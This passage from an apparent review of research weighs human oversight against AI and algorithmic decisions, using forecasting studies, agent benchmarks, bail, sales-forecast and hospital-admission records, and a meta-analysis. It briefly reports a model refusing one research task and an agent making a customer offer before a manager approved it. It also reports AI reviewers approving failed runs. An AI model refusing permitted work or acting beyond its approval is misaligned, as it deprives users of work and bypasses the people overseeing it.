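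Tiwari and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 4,974 questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical series. They used small language models without web search, and the best model had 25% more error than the existing forecasts. But when they combined the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, the combined forecast had 3.35% less error than the existing forecasts. They had recalibrated the existing forecasts first, so correcting over- or underconfidence cannot explain the gain. The language models contributed most in markets with little trading and in small crowds.

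When the models saw the existing forecast before making their own, the possible gain from combining the two fell by half. Seeing the AI's forecast first probably makes people's forecasts less useful too, which is another reason to collect theirs beforehand.

A general weight also doesn't account for people being potentially more useful on some questions than on others. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that AI models performed best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%, and worst when traders were nearly certain. If an AI disagrees with a price of 97%, that is therefore usually a reason to doubt the AI, but its disagreement with a price of 52% may be informative.

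### Leaked answers in tests on past events

To avoid waiting for events, many researchers test AI systems on questions that have already been settled and limit the web search to older pages. This method, called back-testing, can still reveal the answers to the system. For example, a website may add the score to its preview of a match without changing the page's date, so the date filter lets the page through.

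Tao and colleagues measured the effect of leaked outcomes by saving search results while questions were open, then repeating the same searches for 60 of them after the outcomes were known. Even when limited to earlier dates, the new results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. A model's Brier score was 0.080 with the results that leaked the most, compared with 0.224 with the results saved beforehand.

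Leaks make AI look better and people look less useful. In the example where the person's best weight was 14%, suppose leaked answers reduce the AI's apparent error from 1 to 0.7 and leave the correlation at 0.5. The limit a/h then falls to 0.47, below the correlation, so the formula gives the person no positive weight. A company that relied on this back-test would drop a forecaster who would have improved its real forecasts.

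The results in *AIA Forecaster* come mainly from back-tests too, but its researchers checked for leaks. They estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Replacing every forecast on a heavily flagged question with 50% raised the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They also ran the system on open markets, where leaks are impossible. It scored 0.100 on the 64 that soon closed, against 0.111 for the market, but that sample is too small to show which was more accurate.

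### People who forecast with an AI's help

A formula can give a person's forecast a weight of 14%, but people who use an AI and then write down their own forecast choose the weight themselves. Schoenegger and colleagues gave forecasters AI assistants in a preregistered experiment. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that the assistants made people more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. This is evidence that AI can augment human forecasters, but it doesn't show whether they improved on the AI's own forecasts.

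In a separate 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed AI models the median forecast of a human crowd. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), this made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but these were earlier-generation models that skilled forecasters could still beat easily.

When an AI is much better than a person at forecasting, simply combining their forecasts has done worse than using the AI's alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models predicted how well new ventures would do. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining them with the best person's lowered the correlation to 0.67, while combining them with a second strong model's raised it to 0.77, an increase too small to be statistically significant. The study used simple methods of aggregation,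 which may have given the person's predictions too much weight, as in the equal-weight column of the table. Giving them a small weight might still have helped.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reported a pilot experiment that included an AI-alone arm. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three, with or without a language model, but each person forecast ten unresolved Polymarket questions individually. Ming later sorted those who had used a model by how they had worked with it.

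| Group | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people who used AI scored an average of about 0.136, slightly better than people who didn't and far worse than the models alone. Ming emphasizes the nine who beat the models. They scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective. General reasoning ability did not predict who forecast well with AI.

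Nine people are too few to establish this, especially since the groups were not assigned in advance. Teammates also answered the same ten questions, so the nine may have come from a few teams that happened to get easy ones. Oddly, people who mostly adopted the AI's answers had almost twice its error. Perhaps they asked the AI worse questions than the researcher did, as members of the public did with medical chatbots. Ming is preparing a larger, preregistered experiment that will assign people to a way of working where possible.

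## Experiments with agents that act over many steps

To learn whether a person improves the choices of an agent that runs a research project, writes software or fights a simulated wildfire, a researcher usually has to let the person step in while the agent is working. With forecasts, the researcher can combine the person's answer with the AI's afterwards, because both answered the same question. In a task with many steps, the person and the agent face different situations as soon as they make one different choice, so the researcher can't match up their later decisions.

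An early intervention affects everything that follows. Suppose an expert makes a research agent switch to a different data set for its second experiment, and the project ends well. The advice may have been good, or the agent may have been lucky later. *Wink* (2026), a paper about a system that corrects coding agents automatically, describes a related problem in which some agents had already recovered by the time a late correction arrived. The single-move test from chess would help here. The same agent would finish the project many times with the expert's change and many times without it. But a chess program can finish a game with little computation, while a research agent may need days on an expensive processor.

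### Supplying goals and improving choices

A person can also help an agent without making better decisions than it does. If someone asks for a website and mentions halfway through that it has to work on old phones, the site will improve, but only because the agent now knows what they want. Even an instrumentally efficient agent needs this kind of help, since efficiency is about how well an agent pursues its goals, not where those goals come from.

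To separate better judgment from extra information, a researcher can write down the goal and the scoring rule before the run and give them to both the agent and the person. If the person's advice still contains a new requirement or fact, the researcher can add an arm in which the agent starts again alone with that requirement or fact in its instructions. If it does as well as the guided agent, the person supplied information and not better judgment. *AI Harness Engineering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software. When a person has to tell an agent which file to inspect, the paper treats this as a sign that the agent's tools are inadequate.

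Setting a fixed goal is hard when people disagree about what counts as success. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores AI models on how often they agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety projects is more worthwhile. Other researchers match the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. A model that disagrees with those answers may have misjudged which project will work, or it may weigh the possible results differently.

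In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote code for a drawing that had to match a reference image of an animal. In each of 15 rounds, a selector chose between the two latest versions, and an instructor then described what to change. People or GPT-5 filled these roles, and a separate group of people rated how closely the drawings matched the reference.

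| Instructor | Selector | Average rating in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

The drawings were about equally good after the first round. They then improved when people were both instructor and selector, and got worse when GPT-5 was both. With a human instructor, whether a person or GPT-5 selected made no significant difference. People's instructions averaged 18 words and GPT-5's averaged 755, but limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not stop the decline.

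The people were shown the same target as GPT-5, so they seem to have made better choices. But people also judged the results, and GPT-5's ratings showed no overall difference between drawings led by people and those led by AI. The human instructors may have known better what looks similar to other people, which is partly knowledge of the goal. GPT-5 was also a weaker instructor than newer models. With Claude Opus 4.5 as instructor and selector, the rating rose to 2.25, still below the all-human rating of 2.70.

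### Who chooses better experiments

Research tasks with a numerical score don't depend on human raters. *TasteVal* (2026) used eight such tasks to compare AI models with human experts at designing experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published an example that they didn't use in the comparison. The task is to choose the best 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small language model trained on the chosen text predicts new text.

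In each run, a person or a model described an experiment, and a coding agent carried it out and reported the results. The coding agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill could not determine the result. Nobody told the agent whether a person or a model was in charge. The run ended after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor used for AI, or after 120 hours in total.

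The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by the computing time needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took to reach it, where that score is the lower of the two runs' final scores. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

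Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but the multiplier was almost the same when that task was excluded for everyone. Its lead in final results was smaller. On average, it improved on a naive solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert did. The comparison favored the experts in one way, because it used their best attempt but the average of the model's six runs per task. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

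No arm combined an expert with a model, and the experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The study is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than these experts, but it didn't test whether an expert could improve the model's choices. An expert who would do worse over a whole project might still recognize one wasteful experiment and save the model several hours. The separate runs can't show how often this would happen, because the expert and the model had different results to work from after their first experiments.

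The transcripts suggest that an expert might help by telling Claude Fable 5.1 to repeat an experiment with a different random seed before building on a lucky result. The model, which had a multiplier of 1.7, rarely did so. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. But Jaffe and Sherburn could also put the advice to repeat experiments in the model's instructions, and if that worked equally well, nobody would need to supervise each run.

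Testing an expert's contribution would be expensive. Suppose guidance raised the share of runs that reach some target from 50% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a researcher would need about 390 runs with guidance and 390 without. At $282 per run, the runs would cost about $220,000, not including the experts' pay.

A test that would take less work could have people and agents choose from the same list of experiments. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents proposed five small experiments and ranked them, and a separate program attempted all five. An agent's top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one auditors valued most. But there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. If experts ranked the same five before seeing the results, researchers could compare their choices with the agent's. This would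 test only the choice of the next step, not a whole project.

### Limiting a person's options

A designer can let an AI rule out some of a person's options instead of letting the person override the AI freely. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people who each played ten rounds of a wildfire game. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some neighboring tiles.

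An AI agent trained on the game gave every burning tile a score from 0 to 1. The player could choose a tile only if

tile's score + small random boost ≥ best score − ε

ε controls how much freedom the player has. At ε = 1, the player can choose any burning tile. At ε = 0, the player usually has to follow the AI, except when the random boost makes another tile with almost the same score available.

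At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people who played without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. The reward was based on the number of tiles that caught fire, so the gain over the AI was at most about two tiles per game. The AI alone was far better than unaided players, so here less capable people improved a stronger agent's decisions. The players and the AI saw the same forest, so if the result holds, the AI was not instrumentally efficient relative to them.

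The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01) for settings between 0.08 and 0.12. However, the researchers tested about 40 settings and picked the best one using the same games, so luck may have inflated its lead. A new experiment with the setting fixed in advance would provide stronger evidence. It could also include a second program that chooses from the same limited options, to test whether the improvement requires a person.

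The design makes human input useful by removing the options that the AI rates much worse, since overriding the AI to pick one of these is most likely to be a serious mistake. The player chooses only between options that the AI rates almost equally, where its ranking is presumably least reliable and a wrong choice does less harm. Players therefore don't need to know when to trust the AI.

The same rule would stop a person from correcting a large mistake. If KataGo doesn't detect that its encircled group is in danger, it may give a low score to the move that would save the group, and the system would then hide that move from an amateur who sees the danger. Straitouri and colleagues suggest varying ε with the situation, which could solve the problem if the system could detect when the AI's scores are unreliable.

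### The same agent with and without guidance

Some studies run a general-purpose agent on the same tasks with and without a person's help. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents that operate professional software. In the code editor VSCode, letting a person take over raised the success rate of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 6.7% to 66.7% on tasks of one difficulty level. The average number of steps fell from 44.6 to 12.5. When a person could help only if the agent asked, it rarely asked, and the gains were small.

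This is a very large improvement, but a person who takes over may be doing the hard part of the task. To show that people and the agent work well together, the study would also need to measure how well people do the task alone. The gains were smaller for GPT-5, the stronger of the two models tested.

*SPOQ* (2026) added a person only at the planning stage of an automated system for writing software. The share of tests the software passed rose from 96.50% to 99.75%, and the average number of remaining defects per task fell from 0.47 to 0.03. The experiment had only four tasks. People also tend to explain what they want during planning, so clearer goals could account for much of the gain.

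In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork and had experts give feedback on their work. Agents got a second attempt only when they received feedback, so any improvement could come partly from trying again.

A larger study had people do the agent's job. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) simulated office workdays in which other AI agents played the coworkers. Each task had a list of checks, such as getting a manager's approval before making a customer an offer. The researchers set the checks in advance and made sure the agent could learn each requirement from its files or messages.

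Professionals did some of the same workdays, either alone or with an assistant based on OpenAI's Astra 6. The table gives the percentage of checks they met, and then the percentage of workdays on which they met every check.

| | Eight tasks | Another 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6 / 6.2 | Not tested |
| People with Astra 6 | 59.6 / 24.4 | 58.7 / 19.8 |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0 / 8.6 | 85.0 / 46.5 |
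| Astra 6.2 alone | 79.1 / 54.0 | 93.7 / 76.9 |

On the first eight tasks, people working with Astra 6 completed more workdays without a mistake than Astra 6 did alone, although they passed fewer checks overall. This looks like synergy by the stricter measure, but the researchers had chosen eight tasks that models mostly failed through poor judgment. The benchmark also included only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and Astra 6 was one of the four. On the other 28 tasks, Astra 6 did much better without people.

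The people also worked under difficult conditions. They didn't know the company, and the simulated clock ran eight times as fast as a real one, so a workday took them at most an hour. Their assistant couldn't open spreadsheets or documents. People who knew the company and had better tools might have added more.

People came closest to the AI agents on checks of discretion, such as keeping a secret. On comparable workdays, people, many of whom had the assistant, passed 56% of these checks, while the eleven agents averaged 57%. On technical checks, people passed 69% and the agents 95%. A human supervisor might therefore be most useful for deciding what an agent may share, though these averages don't show whether people were right in the cases where the agents were wrong.

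### More attempts instead of more help

A fair test of guidance would give the unguided agent extra computing equal in value to the person's time, much as a chess engine should get more time when its opponent has human help. None of these comparisons of guided and unguided agents appears to have done this. *ProSoftArena* does record how many seconds people spend operating the software, a figure such a test would need.

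Jaffe and Sherburn's results give a rough idea of what the human help would have to achieve. When they made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with computing time, but the total cost rose by 53%. The extra cost was roughly $140 per run, which would pay an expert for about 70 minutes, so an expert would need to provide a similar gain in that time to be equally good value. The estimate is uncertain because the confidence interval for the gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain.

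An agent that succeeds on a second attempt can also make a person's advice look useful when it wasn't. In *CoworkerBench*, Astra 6.2 had three scored runs on each of 94 tasks. It passed 47 tasks on every run, 32 on only some runs, and 15 on none. If it fails one of the 32 and then succeeds after a person gives advice, it might have succeeded without the advice. Success on one of the 15 would be better evidence that the advice helped.

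Using a different AI for the second attempt was no better than using the same one again. When the two best models each ran once, at least one of the two runs succeeded on 79.5% of tasks, compared with 79.9% for two runs by Astra 6.2. A person might bring more variety than a second AI, but the study did not test pairing a person with an AI.

Giving an agent more attempts helps only if someone can recognize the good one, and some mistakes can't be undone. In one task, Astra 6.2 had to reschedule a television program. On two of three workdays, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager approved it. A later success would not take back the offer, but a person who checked the email before it was sent could have stopped it.

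An AI reviewer might not have stopped it. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without showing the models the checks. Each model read the two failed television workdays three times, and all 30 answers were yes. Across the 30 tasks in this test, four of the five models rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed runs.

AI did much better when it was given checks written by people. A human reviewer who had not seen the AI judge's rulings agreed with them 93.1% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. People therefore contributed to the grading mainly by deciding what standards the agent had to meet. Once they had written these down, an AI could apply them about as consistently as people could.

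## Records of people overriding algorithms at work

Records of decisions made at work show what experienced people do when their mistakes have real consequences. Unlike the professionals in the simulated workdays, a bail judge or a sales planner may have used the same algorithm for years, and their mistakes deprive someone of money or freedom. The records also show how people use information the algorithm never received, such as a street festival outside a shop. A test on written cases would miss this.

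Real stakes change how people treat an algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and soon went back to normal. Volunteers in laboratory studies don't face this electoral pressure. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation expect less blame if the case goes wrong.

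### The outcome nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, and eight of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offense, a rate of 10%. If the judge had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on what the other 20 would have done. The court's records don't show whether the judge detained the 20 most dangerous people or the 20 least dangerous. If the judge instead releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court can observe the outcome.

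Random assignment of cases can fill this gap. If a rota decides which judge hears a case, all the judges see a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can learn from the lenient judges' cases what happens to people the strict judges would have detained. When a company introduces an algorithm at different branches on different dates, researchers can also compare the branches that have it with those still waiting.

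In some jobs, such as sales forecasting, researchers can usually judge both the person's decision and the algorithm's, even though only one was used. A shop learns how many jars of jam it sold whether or not a planner changed the algorithm's forecast, so a researcher can score both forecasts against the same sales.

### Sales forecasts

Companies commonly forecast demand with a simple statistical program and let staff adjust the result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer in Britain. The manufacturers' staff changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The table shows the errors on the changed forecasts as a percentage of actual sales. The averages leave out the most extreme values.

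| | Median error, program | Median error, after the change | Average error, program | Average error, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7 | 15.7 | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2 | 43.2 | 32.1 | 64.9 |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0 | 20.9 | 40.9 | 28.5 |

Lowering a forecast reduced both the median and the average error. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average error rose, so a typical increase helped slightly, but a minority made the forecast much worse. About a third of these increases were in the wrong direction.

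The manufacturers' larger increases were also more often in the right direction (74%) than their smaller ones (55%). *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains that making a large change takes courage, so people usually do it only for a good reason. Staff seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

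Overall, the manufacturers' staff reduced the average error of the forecasts they changed by 3.6 percentage points. If they had made only the downward changes, the reduction would have been about nine points. (Fildes and Goodwin put it at more than 20, but that is the gain on the lowered forecasts alone.)

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, they were often estimating how much stock would be enough for all but the most extreme demand, so they deliberately aimed above the most likely figure. The score that makes their increases look disastrous therefore measured a goal they often did not have, as with AlphaGo's half-point wins.

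The statistical program was also easy to improve on. When the retailer's staff lowered a forecast, they reduced the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have reduced it to 14.7%.

Scoring both forecasts against sales also has a weakness, because a forecast can affect how much a company sells. If a planner lowers a forecast, the company may order less stock. If the product then sells out, the low forecast looks accurate even if demand was higher. This may explain part of the advantage of downward changes, although Fildes and Goodwin's explanation, that people are too optimistic about promotions and price cuts, is also plausible.

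In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found a similar pattern in later records, covering about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and downward adjustments again did better than upward ones. They found only weak evidence that staff made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Staff often seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead.

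The pattern also holds for AI forecasts. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* summarizes a 2022 study by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl of 30 million forecasts at a large European grocery chain. Planners changed about 5% of them, and only half of the changes improved accuracy. Planners often adjusted for weather or discounts that the AI had already taken into account, much as radiologists counted the same shadow twice. When planners knew something that the AI could not, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, more than 70% of their changes could be improvements.

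The most encouraging result comes from a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profit was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could override the forecasts that went into the chain's inventory algorithm than when the algorithm ran without human intervention. The experiment confirmed that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. A merchant might sensibly overstock a part that earns a lot and costs little to store, even though this makes the forecast less accurate.

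### Weather forecasts

Forecasts don't affect the weather, so weather services can also score people and computers on the same days. In 2014, the US Weather Prediction Center reviewed two decades of its own forecasts and found that its staff had predicted heavy rain for the next day 20% to 40% better than two American computer models, and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one. As with sales, large changes to temperature forecasts generally brought large improvements. But the staff did not beat the best combinations of several model runs after a program had corrected these for known biases. Much of the staff's improvement apparently came from corrections that software could learn to make.

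The models have improved again since then. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures. The 2014 gains are therefore a poor guide to how much a forecaster adds in 2026. A current estimate would need to compare forecasters with the best AI guidance they had on the same day.

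### Bail decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses random assignment to study 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

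A judge may override the algorithm simply because they prefer to detain more people, which is no sign of skill or of its absence. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends, and the rate covers only released defendants. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets an effect of zero.

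The algorithm's misconduct rate can't be observed directly, because the judges detained some of the people it would have released. To estimate it, the researchers took all defendants below a risk score cutoff and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of this group that the judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, because the algorithm would release everyone in the group. Repeating this with other cutoffs gave the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

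Using random assignment, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If they had instead assumed only that each detained defendant might or might not have offended, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The defendants they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, including those they detained. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, though not the number of offenses.

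The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is evidence that a few people can improve a system that outperforms most of their colleagues. But the 10% figure has a standard error of about six points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. Luck is unlikely to explain all the differences between judges, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (correlation 0.64).

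It was hard to tell the better judges from the weaker ones without such an analysis. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, and experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offense while on release. The grouping is rough, however, because the "high-skill" group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

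A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 cases in which it was random whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The researchers counted a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then offended or missed court, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have done neither on a signature bond.

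Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. It raised agreement with the PSA's recommendations by only about six percentage points, to 75%. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly conclude from a review that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers could still put bounds on how well it would have done. In most disagreements, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the researchers could see the outcome. They lacked the outcome only where the judge set cash bail against the PSA's advice, which happened in 7% to 9% of cases. Even on the assumptions most favorable to the PSA, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as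 the PSA, also made recommendations that were harsher and less accurate than the judge's decisions.

These findings are weaker evidence of the judge's skill than they seem. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge set it in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants went on to commit a new violent offense, so by that measure almost every cash bail counts as a mistake, and the more lenient decision-maker nearly always scores better. The same score with a higher threshold for cash bail might have matched or outperformed the judge. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate constant, which may be why the two studies disagree. The Dane County results also come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

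### Hiring

Like courts, employers are missing some outcomes, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have worked out. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test recommended applicants, but managers could hire someone else. An earlier summary of the paper reports that the companies introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that new employees then stayed about 15% longer.

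This result shows that the test improved hiring, but not that managers should always follow it, since they could have improved on the score by combining it with their own knowledge. But among managers who faced similar groups of applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often than others made worse hires on average.

The comparison between managers is weaker evidence than the staggered introduction of the test, because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. A manager at an unpopular branch may have to overrule the test when the best applicants turn down the job. Length of employment is also an incomplete measure of a good hire. A manager who chooses a faster worker who will leave after a year over a slower one who will stay for two would do badly on that measure, but might still be right.

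### A test of whether the expert knows something more

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to detect from records alone whether an expert who is less accurate than an algorithm still has useful knowledge. The paper applies it to 3,617 patients who came to one of three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, but omits whether the patient takes blood thinners.

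The test works as follows:

1. For each case, collect the facts the algorithm uses, the expert's judgment and the actual outcome.
2. Pair cases in which these facts are the same, or as similar as possible.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgments, so that each patient gets the decision made for the other.
4. Count the errors in the new set of judgments.
5. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the swapped judgments do as well as the real ones.

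If the expert uses only the facts the algorithm has, swapping the expert's judgments between the two patients in a pair should make no difference to accuracy on average. If the real judgments are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, the expert could tell apart patients who looked identical to the algorithm.

Most pairs are uninformative, because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. Among the 1,000 most similar pairs, all of which matched exactly, 44 were informative. In 42 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home, so a swap would have made both decisions wrong. In the other two, a swap would have corrected both. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, this result would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

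The doctors passed the test even though simple rules based on the score were more accurate. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed almost no additional serious cases.

Passing means that the expert knows something no algorithm limited to the same facts could capture. That knowledge may still be of little use, and passing does not show that the expert should have the final say. The doctors made 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients than random choices within the pairs would have produced. A hospital might gain more by adding a question about blood thinners to the checklist.

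Failing the test is harder to interpret. The expert may know nothing extra, or there may be too few informative pairs to detect what the expert knows. With only the 100 closest pairs, the same doctors would have narrowly failed because only six pairs were informative, even though five of those favored the doctors.

The test can also mislead if the expert's decision affects the outcome. Patients can have an urgent procedure in hospital only after someone admits them, so being admitted could make them look as if they had needed admission. This risk is reduced because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and because the researchers also counted patients who went home and had to return within 30 days.

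Researchers can match cases exactly when an algorithm uses nine simple facts, but not when an AI reads a patient's whole record, because no two records are alike. They could instead pair cases to which the AI gives the same estimate. An expert who passes this version of the test can predict some of the AI's errors, so the AI is not epistemically efficient relative to that expert. The expert may have extra information or may make better use of the same record.

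### Older algorithms and current AI

Most of the algorithms in these records are very simple compared with current AI. The Glasgow-Blatchford score and the bail judges' risk score add up points, and the sales programs mostly extended past trends. The size of people's gains over these tools should not carry over to current AI, as the weather record suggests.

Current AI can also use some of the information that gave people an advantage. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The algorithm used only a few facts from that report, but a language model could read all of it, including the notes on mental illness and threats to witnesses. But a planner who has heard about a competitor's plans over lunch still has an advantage.

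People's habits are more likely to carry over. Planners raised AI forecasts too far, as earlier planners had with statistical ones, and did best when they had a specific reason for a change. But their reactions may differ. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from an AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model.

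The differences between individual judges probably carry over too, so it is worthwhile for an organization to record each person's overrides and the reasons for them. If 70% of a planner's overrides improve the forecast, about 50 overrides are usually enough to distinguish this from chance, but about 800 are needed if only 55% do. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

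## Results pooled across many tasks

Planners, judges and doctors work under such different conditions that results for one profession are weak evidence about another. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments statistically and can show whether they share a pattern. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons in total.

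Some experiments counted right answers and others rated the quality of a text, so the researchers converted every result to the same unit, called Hedges' g:

g = (combination's average score − baseline's average score) / typical spread of participants' scores

In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working with the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone. If participants' scores typically differed from their average by ten points, g would be −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

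| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the experiments found augmentation but not synergy. The last row matters most for supervising a capable AI, because it covers the 249 of 370 comparisons in which the AI was the stronger party. In these, the combination did clearly worse than the AI alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is mainly evidence about people who receive an AI's advice and can reject it.

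The figure of 0.64 may be somewhat too high. Small studies tended to report larger augmentation than big ones, a common sign that disappointing results stayed unpublished. The researchers found no such sign for synergy.

### Differences between tasks

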